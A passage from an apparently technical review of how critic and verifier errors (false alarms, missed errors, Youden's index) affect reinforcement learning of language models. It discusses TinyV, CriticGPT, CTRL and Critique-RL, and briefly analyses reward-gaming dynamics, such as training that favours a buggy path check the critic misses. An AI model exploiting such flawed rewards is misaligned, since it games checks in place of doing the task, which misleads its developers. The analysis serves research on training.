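Egashira and colleagues chose which answers their checkers would reject. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the rejections that a widely used rule-based checker makes by itself. They collected 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that the checker had rejected, and had two language models judge them again. Both models considered 38.5% of the rejected answers correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The checker had usually rejected correct answers because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

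The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not a false alarm rate, which would be a share of correct answers. For a critic, it would mean that more than a third of the answers it flagged were correct.

Early in training, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on about 50% of questions. Language models judging the same attempts found all eight wrong on 35%. So on roughly 15% of questions, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, as in the example with a single correct answer. The gap narrowed later in training.

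Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck answers the checker had rejected and restore the reward for those TinyV classified as correct. Qwen2.5-7B learned faster with TinyV and finished with higher average accuracy.

| Test | Rule checker alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
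| **Average** | **51.82%** | **54.46%** |

Gupta and Joshi cite the two averages as evidence that wrong rejections lower the final result as well as slow progress. But nearly all of the gap comes from HardVerify-Math, a test that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check with rules. On the other three tests, the averages are 49.54% and 49.72%. A second policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and an average of 1.6 points on the others.

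The harm therefore seems to be concentrated in the kinds of problem where the checker wrongly rejects answers. It may also be larger here than in ordinary training, because the researchers chose training questions on which the checker had already rejected correct answers. But they graded the other three tests with the same rule-based checker, which could hide improvements in answers it fails to recognise. TinyV may also have accepted some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that no rate is reported for this.

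### Models that reject correct code

A critic that explains its verdicts may reject more correct work than one that gives only a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* compares three prompts on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. The first prompt asks only whether the program meets the requirement, the second also asks for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and a fix. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o's results changed the most between prompts.

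| Prompt for GPT-4o | Correct HumanEval programs rejected | Correct MBPP programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain. But it rejected 184 correct programs with the verdict alone and 451 when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, rejected about as many correct programs with an explanation as without one, and Mistral Small rejected fewer with one.

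Most of the reasons given for wrong rejections were hallucinated flaws. Of 4,190 explanations, 48% were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that could prove it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13% on a nonexistent error at a boundary, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

This study, Mahmud's tests on hardware designs, and Shen, Zhang and Wang's tests on Django patches measured only judging and did not train a model on the judgments. Plesner and colleagues trained a policy with model judges of code, but both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, so we can infer little from their results about training with a critic that rejects most correct code. No published training run appears to have used such a critic.

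Experiments with judges in other fields also do not isolate the effect of false alarms. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used a range of model judges to train policies on medical, legal and financial tasks. On difficult medical questions, two judges had nearly the same F1, about 0.76, measured against the verdicts of stronger models. Training with Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B produced one that scored below the untrained model. Judges with the same F1 can differ in how many errors they miss and how many false alarms they raise, but the researchers did not determine which mistakes caused which result.

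### Are false alarms less harmful than missed errors?

The most direct comparison comes from Rad and colleagues, who trained a policy to write code with random mistakes in its rewards, varying both kinds of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. At a Youden's index ($J$) of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most mistakes were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances therefore did somewhat more damage at the same $J$.

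The difficulty of the tasks may explain this. Rad and colleagues' formula for the difference in average advantage, $J/\sigma$, depends on the standard deviation of the rewards, which is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the average reward. Suppose 25% of a policy's answers are correct. One critic catches every error but flags 70% of correct answers, so $q$ is 0.075. Another flags no correct answers but misses 70% of errors, so $q$ is 0.775. Both have a $J$ of 0.3, but the difference in advantage is 1.14 with the first critic and 0.72 with the second.

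The formula describes very large groups. In groups of eight, the first critic often rejects every answer, and the figures fall to about 0.72 and 0.62. False alarms still do less damage, but only because most answers are wrong. If 75% of the answers were correct, the two figures would swap. Rad and colleagues' policy scored only 20.8 even with accurate rewards, so their result may not apply to a policy that usually succeeds.

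Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments also varied the two error rates separately, but they cannot settle the question because each mistake affected a whole group of answers. Rejecting every correct answer in a group makes all the rewards equal, and so does accepting every wrong one. Either mistake removes the training signal, so swapping the two rates does not change the advantages, except in groups with formatting penalties.

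False alarms have a practical advantage because a developer can test the critic's claim. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* describes a filter that uses the critic's proposed fix to do this. The filter runs the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturns the critic's rejection if both versions pass and give the same outputs, which means the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fixed version fails.

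Averaged over five models, the filter reduced the rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs that the models accepted rose by less than one percentage point on either benchmark. These gains depend partly on the benchmark's tests, and a developer who already had good tests could use them to judge the program directly. When the tests are weak, comparing the outputs of the original and fixed programs can still help, because a fix that doesn't change the output suggests that the bug was invented.

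A developer can also estimate the false alarm rate by having a second model re-check a random sample of rejections, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes. Suppose a critic accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. The second model re-checks 60 of the rejected answers and finds that 12 were correct, which suggests that the critic wrongly rejected about 120 of the 600. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, the critic rejected about 120 of 520 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 23%. If some of the accepted answers contain errors the critic missed, the rate is higher.

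When a critic misses an error, the developer has no claim to test. Critique B says the buggy file function is correct and gives no path to try or fix to run. To find the `startswith` bug, someone would have to review the whole function again.

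## Deciding how many false complaints to accept

Catching more errors usually means accepting more hallucinated flaws, so a developer has to decide how many false complaints each additional caught error is worth. Researchers' advice on this seems to conflict, partly because they have different uses in mind. A person may read a critique, a model may use it to revise an answer, or a training run may turn it into a reward.

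### What researchers recommend

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tolerate over-sensitive checks in training but accept lower recall in a reviewer whose comments people read, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A training task can also come with extra details about what counts as correct, so a check can enforce the instructions exactly. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended, and a mistake produces a false complaint. The researchers warn that using one verifier for both purposes risks failure in both. But they report no experiment comparing policies trained with more and less sensitive checks, so their advice about training rests on judgement.

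Jin and colleagues argue that a critic guiding revision can omit errors but must not mislead, since the policy may notice an omitted error on its own. In one of their tests, on 60 competition mathematics problems, a larger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0% when it revised its answers using critiques from a small model that solved only 40% of the problems on its first attempt. That is a gain of two problems, and they did not test revision without a critique for comparison. In training, their filter for bad critiques also relaxes the requirement that the critic not mislead.

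When a critique is used as a reward, Rad and colleagues recommend measuring Youden's index, J, early in training. They argue that more training will not help if J is 0 or less. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advice to maximise J, but they mainly conclude in their own survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, as in the plateaus and collapses described earlier.

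### How Youden's index controls learning

The case for J comes from a short calculation. Let $m$ be the share of wrong answers that the critic passes and $f$ the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the critic passes it and 0 otherwise. Correct answers then earn $1-f$ on average and wrong answers earn $m$, so the gap between them is

$$(1-f) - m = J$$

This equals Youden's index because recall is $1-m$.

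GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, the average in a large group is

$$q = (1-p)(1-f) + pm = (1-f) - Jp$$

Correct answers are therefore $Jp$ above the average, and wrong answers are $J(1-p)$ below it. The gap between them is $J$, and dividing it by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the difference in advantage from earlier, $J/\sigma$.

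To see what this does to the policy, Rad and colleagues model it as a choice between a correct answer and a wrong one, and treat training as a long series of very small steps. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other term on the right is positive as long as the policy gives some correct and some wrong answers, so the sign of J decides the direction:

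- Above 0, wrong answers become rarer.
- At 0, their share drifts by chance.
- Below 0, wrong answers take over.

A smaller J slows learning. The researchers estimate that training with a critic whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Learning also slows when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then small. If the policy never produces a correct answer, it can't learn one this way, however good the critic is.

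The result depends on the training method. Some versions of GRPO subtract the average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. In these versions, the difference in advantage is exactly J, so two critics with the same J give the same average training signal.

Other training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The share of wrong answers then settles between zero and its starting level, at a point that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi point out that longer training may not make up for a poor critic then.

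### Tests of the prediction

Rad and colleagues tested the calculation by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real tests, then randomly changed the results at chosen rates. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

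| Errors missed | False alarm rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The policy improved or got worse as the sign of J predicted, but not always at the speed its size implied. At J = −0.1, the policy lost nearly all its ability, although a value so close to zero should have caused only a slow decline. The researchers suggest that the policy wrote longer answers as it got worse. Answers that ran past the length limit earned no reward, which would have pushed the true J lower.

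As the previous section noted, missed errors did more damage than false alarms at a J of 0.3, so J does not determine the best balance between the two failures. Rad and colleagues predict that errors disappear faster at the end of training with a critic that never raises false alarms. They say that this result supports their prediction, but in the experiment that critic produced the worse policy.

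The prediction applies to a policy that has almost stopped making mistakes, whereas this one still failed more than 80% of the problems. Near the end of successful training, a critic with no false alarms gives almost every answer a reward of 1. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small, so the rare answer it flags gets a large negative advantage. False alarms keep the standard deviation high, which brings that advantage closer to zero. In theory, it is therefore better to tolerate false alarms while most answers are wrong and reduce them as the policy improves. Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in each run, so they did not test this.

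The formula has not always held for other models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for some of the questions. With 40% reversed (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed (J = 0.4), where the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse.

In another study they cite, random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute the cause. The training method may have strengthened behaviors the model already had, or its earlier training data may have included the benchmark problems.

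### When one value of J hides the problem

The calculation assumes that the critic's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. If the critic treats some kinds of error differently, each kind has its own J.

Suppose a critic reviews versions of the function that opens files inside `/safedir`. It flags 90% of the versions with no path check but only 10% of those with the `startswith` bug. It also flags 35% of the correct versions, perhaps because it often objects to `commonpath`. J is then 0.55 for a missing check and −0.25 for the `startswith` bug. A correct version gets an average reward of 0.65 and a `startswith` version gets 0.90, so training favours the bug over the correct code.

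If four-fifths of the wrong versions have no path check, the critic's overall recall is 74% and its overall J is 0.39. A developer who measured only overall J would expect steady improvement.

The `startswith` bug can persist even if the critic never objects to `commonpath`. If the critic always misses the bug and reports nonexistent flaws equally often in buggy and correct versions, J for that bug is 0, so the reward doesn't favor the correct version.

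### Unequal error rates and the advice to favour precision

Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately when they trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems. They tested 25 settings, nearly all with a single run. The table gives the best score in each setting, measured with accurate tests. The policy scored 0.487 before training and reached 0.900 with accurate rewards.

| False alarm rate | 5% of errors missed | 15% missed | 30% missed | 40% missed | 50% missed |
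|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The score fell below 0.86 only when the false-alarm and missed-error rates were both at least 40%. Comparing settings with the two rates swapped may suggest which failure is worse. For example, the best score was 0.878 with 5% false alarms and 50% missed errors, and 0.896 with the rates reversed.

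But each mistake affected a whole group of answers, as noted earlier. With a false alarm rate of $f$ and a miss rate of $m$, a group's advantages are

- correct with probability $(1-f)(1-m)$,
- reversed with probability $fm$,
- zero the rest of the time.

Swapping $f$ and $m$ leaves all three probabilities unchanged, except for a negligible effect from formatting penalties. The average advantage is the correct advantage multiplied by $J = 1-f-m$.

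Settings with the rates swapped should therefore differ only by chance. In the table they differ by up to 0.026, in no consistent direction, so we can learn little from a single run. Plesner and colleagues accordingly state that the grid does not establish a general preference between precision and recall.

In the bottom right cell, the policy improved from 0.487 to 0.781 even though J is 0. The penalty for leaving out a code block stayed accurate throughout, so the policy could still learn to present a complete program. A critic with no useful verdicts can therefore appear to work if the policy is learning from another part of the reward.

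An earlier version of the paper advised developers to increase a verifier's precision, even if that lowered recall. This advice was based mainly on comparing the two model judges described earlier, and the current version drops it because that comparison does not isolate the effect of precision. Gupta and Joshi still cite the advice, and list the choice between favouring precision and maximising J as an open disagreement.

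The advice to favour precision is also easy to misread, because a verifier's precision and recall describe the answers it accepts, while a critic's describe the errors it reports. For a critic, the advice meant catching more errors, even if that produced more false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues favour precision in a reviewer for people, they mean making fewer false complaints, even if the reviewer misses more errors. They tolerate over-sensitive checks in training, which agrees with the earlier advice.

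### Two critics with the same J

Two imaginary critics show why the best balance depends on the use. Each reads the same 1,000 answers, of which 200 are flawed, and makes at most one complaint per answer. Critic A misses 40% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Critic B misses 10% and has a false alarm rate of 35%, so both have a J of 0.55.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 120 | 180 |
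| Errors missed | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 280 |
| Precision | 75% | 39% |
| Share of passed answers that are flawed | 9.5% | 3.7% |

#### When people read the complaints

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of showing someone a complaint:

$$P(\text{true}) \times S - V - P(\text{false}) \times F$$

Here $S$ is the cost saved by catching a real error, $V$ is the cost of checking the complaint, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. They do not publish values for these costs, so suppose that $S$ is 10, $V$ is 2 and $F$ is 3. A complaint from critic A is worth

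$$0.75 \times 10 - 2 - 0.25 \times 3 = 4.75$$

and one from critic B is worth only 0.09. Over all 1,000 answers, critic A's complaints are worth 760 and critic B's are worth 40, even though critic B catches 60 more errors.

Suppose critic B is the same model as critic A, but instructed to be bolder. It repeats all of critic A's complaints and adds 300 new ones, of which 60 are true. Each new complaint has an expected value of −2.4, so the reader would be better off without them, but critic B's average doesn't show this loss.

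A developer should therefore judge a bolder setting by the complaints it adds. The formula gives a positive value when the probability that a complaint is true exceeds

$$\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

which is 5/13, or about 38%, with these costs. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That would clear the threshold if those comments were the true ones, although people can ignore a true comment or act on a false one.

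Of the 300 added complaints, 20% are true, which is exactly the share of answers that are flawed. Whenever two settings have the same J, the one that produces more complaints raises recall and the false alarm rate by the same amount, so its extra complaints are true only as often as answers are flawed. For the human reader assumed here, critic B becomes the better choice only if more than 38% of the answers are flawed.

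Higher stakes can also justify critic B. With the original 200 flawed answers, it becomes the better choice if catching an error saves more than 22, as it might with a security hole. Nitpicks weaken the case for B. They are true, but if fixing them saves nothing, the reader loses 2 by checking each one. Because these amounts vary between projects, OpenAI lets developers adjust the reviewer's balance with written guidelines.

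#### When the critique selects training examples

If the policy learns by imitating the answers that the critic passes, critic B gives it cleaner examples, with only 3.7% flawed compared with 9.5% for critic A. Critic B also discards 280 sound answers, but the policy can generate more.

New answers make up for the correct ones lost to false alarms only if the false alarms are spread evenly across tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Filtering with such a verifier would leave mostly easy examples, even if nearly all of them were correct.

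#### When the critique becomes a reward

The cost formula gives one reason to prefer critic B in training. No person checks each complaint, so $V$ is close to 0. If $S$ is still 10, critic B is worth more than critic A whenever a false alarm costs less than 2.5. This is only a rough guide because the effects of wrong rewards do not simply add up.

For random mistakes, $J/\sigma$ gives a better comparison. The table shows the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong answers in very large groups.

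| Share of answers that are wrong | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 1.35 |

Critic A gives the clearer signal until about 55% of the policy's answers are wrong, after which critic B does. In groups of eight, the differences are smaller but the order is the same. If the training method does not divide by the standard deviation, both critics give a difference of 0.55 at every level of difficulty.

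OpenAI's tolerance for over-sensitive checks therefore makes most sense on tasks that the policy often gets wrong. On tasks that the policy almost always gets right, most complaints from a critic like B are about sound answers, and B gives a weaker signal than critic A.

### A procedure for choosing the balance

A developer can use these results to choose a balance in four steps.

1. Decide who or what will read the critique. For a human reader, estimate the three costs and show a complaint only if it is likely enough to be true. For a model that revises its answers, prefer a cautious critic unless a reliable check can discard bad revisions. For selecting examples to imitate, accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors. For a reward, make sure that J is clearly above 0 before comparing settings.

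2. Find out whether complaints can be checked cheaply. If a script can test them automatically, the critic can be bolder, because most of its false complaints will not reach the reader or the reward. Vague complaints need a stricter threshold.

3. Estimate how many answers are flawed by checking a random sample that includes answers the critic passed. Repeat this as the policy improves, because added complaints are less likely to be true when errors are rare. If the reward divides by the standard deviation, a bold critic suits tasks that the policy mostly fails, and a cautious one suits tasks that it mostly solves.

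4. Look for patterns in the missed errors. Measure recall for each common kind of error and compare it with the false alarm rate on correct answers to the same tasks. If recall is no higher, the reward does not discourage that error, whatever the overall J. Making the critic bolder helps only if it starts to flag that error more often than it flags correct work. Otherwise, add a separate test for the error before using the critic's verdicts as a reward.

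## Training a critic to be bolder or more cautious

A critic's balance between missed errors and hallucinated flaws depends on the answers it trains on and what it is rewarded for. Some training choices only make the critic bolder or more cautious, so that it reports more flaws or fewer. Others make it better at telling sound answers from flawed ones, which can reduce both failures.

### Planted bugs as training data

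For most of CriticGPT's training examples, a contractor inserted a bug into code written by ChatGPT. The contractor described the bug in a review comment, then ranked that comment against three critiques written by models. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on such rankings and used it to train the critic.

Contractors can rank critiques more easily when they know the bug. For example, critique C of the file function described the real `startswith` bug and an invented one, while critique D contained only nitpicks. A contractor who doesn't know the bug must work out whether `/safedir_private/keys.txt` passes the check, and might prefer D because nothing in it is false. A contractor with a description of the bug can see immediately that only C identified it. The description doesn't help the contractor judge C's invented complaint about dots, so planted bugs probably do more to train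 the critic to avoid missed errors than hallucinated flaws.

The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A bug that the critic misses half the time has an 88% chance of passing this test, and one that it misses 5% of the time has a 14% chance. The test removes most of the easy bugs, which are of little use for training because nearly every critique would mention them. The researchers didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler. They also updated the contractors' critic twice, so that later bugs were hard for an early version of CriticGPT and not only for ChatGPT.

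Planted bugs would be poor training data if edited code were easy to recognize, because the critic could learn to detect the edits instead of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from original code, and small models did poorly.

Critics trained only on rankings for unedited code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, as rated by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too often about these critiques, which made the reward model worse. They give no figures for this, and disagreement may not be the only cause, because many unedited answers contain no serious bug to learn from.

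### The share of sound answers

A critic's training data must also include correct answers, or training won't teach it to approve any. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to critique a mathematical solution step by step, then judge it true or false. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. About 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the model quickly learned to call nearly everything wrong. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem.

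The arithmetic of the reward explains the collapse. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, a critic with miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$ earns on average

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)(1-f)$$

When $p$, the share of flawed answers, is 0.75, a critic that rejects everything earns an average reward of 0.75 without reading the answers. A critic that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of sound answers earns 0.775, which is hardly more for a much harder task. On balanced data, the same two critics earn 0.50 and 0.75. The average reward then simplifies to $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's index, so rewarding correct verdicts amounts to rewarding $J$.

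A developer can also keep unbalanced data and give the two classes equal weight in the reward. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, with a critic that reads a web page's source code and predicts which of its requirements the page meets. Browser tests supply the true answers. The critic's reward is its accuracy on the failed requirements plus its accuracy on the met ones, minus 1, which is J for that page. If a page meets all or none of its requirements, the researchers rescale the critic's accuracy to the same range.

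Changing the weights or the mix of answers should make the critic bolder or more cautious. Yang and colleagues compared only two mixes, so their result shows how to avoid a collapse but not how finely a developer can adjust the balance this way. A critic trained on a set in which half the answers are flawed may also be too bold for a policy whose answers are nearly all sound.

### Reward from human ratings

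CriticGPT's reward model predicted contractors' overall ratings of critiques. The contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. Without search at run time, the resulting critic was the cautious version described earlier, which could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs.

McAleese and colleagues blame this caution for the loss of recall, but they also note that CriticGPT was trained with less computation than the production version of ChatGPT. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model trained on a similar scale, so part of the apparent loss came from comparing it with a model trained with more computation.

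The critic may be cautious because raters can check an invented bug more easily than they can notice a missed one. Planted bugs are the exception, because the rater already knows about them. This would explain why the critic missed planted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did but was less comprehensive on natural ones. Conciseness also counted in the ratings, and each extra comment makes a critique longer.

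### Reward from the revised answer

Human ratings are expensive, but researchers can also measure a critic's usefulness by what happens when a model follows its advice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code critic called CTRL on this idea in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as both the critic and the code-writing model, and trained only the critic.

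The training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote critiques using the test results. The researchers instructed it to praise the program briefly if it passed, advise starting again if it failed completely, and explain the failing test if it failed in part. They then removed the test results and trained the critic to write the same critiques without them. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and the coding model revised the program once for each. A critique scored 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 if it did not.

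The table shows what each stage did on CodeContests, a set of competition problems on which 7.9% of first attempts were correct.

| Critic | Errors missed (estimate) | False alarm rate (estimate) | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19% | 34% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After supervised training | 4% | 63% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 37% | 5.1% | 11% |

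The last two columns follow from the reported changes in pass rates. The first two are estimates from F1 scores, which the paper gives separately for passing and failing programs. The paper lists 93% for passing programs and 45% for failing ones, which is impossible when so few programs pass, so the labels are probably swapped. The estimates depend on the labels being swapped and on the critic having judged the same first attempts.

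On these figures, supervised training made the critic very bold, perhaps because most of its examples concerned failing programs. Reinforcement learning then made it more cautious. It missed more errors, but it broke far fewer correct programs, and its complaints led to more repairs. J rose from about 0.33 to 0.53, so the critic also became better at telling correct programs from failing ones. But few programs were correct to begin with, so the rates for correct programs are imprecise.

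The trained critic was also more cautious on MBPP+, where 78% of first attempts were correct. Revisions based on its feedback fixed 2.4% of all programs and broke 1.4%, while those based on the untrained critic's feedback fixed 3.5% and broke 3.5%.

This reward does not depend on whether the critique is true. If the critic invents a flaw and the coding model rewrites the whole program, the critique still earns full reward as long as the new version passes. CTRL's critiques led to larger rewrites, with an average similarity between the original and revised programs of 0.31, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model criticised its own code. Xie and colleagues see this as a willingness to recommend major changes when needed. They did not measure how many of the complaints were true, so the fall in false alarms applies only to the verdicts.

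The benefit also depends on which model revises the code. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the code, CTRL improved the results on CodeContests more than the untrained critic did, but on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the results were better with the untrained critic (35.4%, against 33.4% with CTRL).

### Three formulas and two kinds of critic

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied more closely how rewards based on revision change a critic's behaviour. They trained a critic for school mathematics problems with three different formulas. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $y$ the original answer and $y'$ the revised one. The first formula rewards a correct revision, and the second rewards the improvement:

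$$r_{\text{refine}} = R(y') \qquad\qquad r_{\Delta} = R(y') - R(y)$$

The third gives most of the credit for corrections:

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a wrong answer becomes right} \\ 0.2 & \text{if a right answer stays right} \\ 0 & \text{if the revised answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The first two formulas made the critic conservative. Revision spoiled fewer correct answers but did not correct many more wrong ones. The third formula made the critic aggressive, and revision corrected more wrong answers but still spoiled correct ones. None of the three produced satisfactory final accuracy.

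It makes sense that the first two formulas had the same effect, since they differ only by $R(y)$, the score of the original answer, which the critique cannot change. Subtracting $R(y)$ changes how noisy the training signal is but not its average direction.

A simple model shows why the third behaves differently. Suppose the critic is unsure about an answer and thinks it is wrong with probability $p$. If the critic approves, the answer stays as it is. If it complains, the reviser fixes a wrong answer with probability $s$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. Complaining increases the expected reward when

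$$p\,s\,V_{\text{fix}} > (1-p)\,b\,V_{\text{keep}}$$

where $V_{\text{fix}}$ is the reward gained by fixing a wrong answer and $V_{\text{keep}}$ is the reward lost by spoiling a right one. Both are 1 in the first two formulas, but $V_{\text{keep}}$ is only 0.2 in the third. If the reviser fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones, the critic should complain only when $p$ exceeds 60% under the first two formulas, but as soon as it exceeds 23% under the third.

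A critic that approves whenever it is unsure will be right about most sound answers and wrong about many flawed ones, and one that complains when unsure will do the reverse. Xi and colleagues found that under each of the three reward formulas, training made the critic better at judging one class of answer and worse at judging the other. They suggest that this is because all three formulas reward what the reviser does and none directly rewards a correct verdict, so the critic can gain reward more easily by changing how readily it complains than by learning to recognise errors.

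### Rewarding the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' remedy, also called Critique-RL, trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not, and nothing depends on the revision. In the second, the reward is

$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{dis}}$ is the reward for a correct verdict. A penalty also discourages the critic from moving far from where the first stage left it. During the first stage, the critic became better at judging both right and wrong answers.

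The table compares critics based on Qwen2.5-3B. Answer accuracy is measured after revision, and verdict accuracy is the share of original answers that the critic correctly judged to be right or wrong.

| Training of the critic | MATH answers | MATH verdicts | GSM8K answers | GSM8K verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 66.0% | – |
| Supervised only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 76.3% |
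| CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 75.9% | 87.4% |

On MATH, Critique-RL's verdicts were 13.5 points more accurate than those of CTRL's method, but its revised answers were only 2.5 points more accurate, because a model can correctly judge its answer to be wrong and still be unable to fix it. The gain in verdict accuracy is the relevant one for a developer who uses the verdict as a reward. The researchers report the best results from each training run, so these figures may be slightly too high.

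In ablation tests on MATH, verdict accuracy was still 79.7% without the first stage, because the second stage also rewards correct verdicts. When the second stage omitted that reward and the accompanying penalty, verdict accuracy was 77.7%. Replacing $r_{\text{refine}}$ with the aggressive formula in the second stage made little difference, with verdict accuracy at 82.0% and answer accuracy at 47.7%. The choice of formula seems to matter much less once the critic judges answers well and is still rewarded for it.

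Meng and colleagues tested the same order of training on web pages. For the first 15 updates, their critic's reward was J alone. After that, it was the average improvement over three revisions plus 0.2 times J. Their system uses one model to write the page, criticise it and revise it, and trains all three roles together.

| Critic's reward | WebRise, first draft | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first draft | WebGen-Bench, revised |
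|---|---|---|---|---|
| J only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| J first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

The staged reward produced the best pages on both benchmarks, and Meng and colleagues take this as support for teaching diagnosis first. But the first drafts were also better, and revision improved them no more than with J alone. Because the three roles share one model, the staged reward may have helped mainly by improving how the model writes pages. Better drafts also leave less to fix, so we can't tell from the table which critic was best.

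### Training the model that receives the criticism

A hallucinated flaw does less harm if the model that reads it can reject it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained this ability and left the critic alone. A model answered a science question, received a comment that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed agreement, and then answered again. The reward depended on both answers:

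| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Giving up a right answer lowers the reward by 1.6 compared with keeping it, while fixing a wrong one raises the reward by 1.1 compared with leaving it wrong, so these rewards favour caution. In the earlier example, they would raise the threshold for changing an answer from 60% to 69%.

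On three science benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B after criticism rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. Rewarding only the final answer had almost no effect. With the four-case reward and extra weight on the second answer, the model corrected 8.1% of all answers and changed 1.7% from right to wrong, compared with 2.8% and 2.7% before training. The full system also used a separate model to settle the final answer. This raised corrections to 13.5%, but it also raised changes from right to wrong to 4.6%, more than before training.

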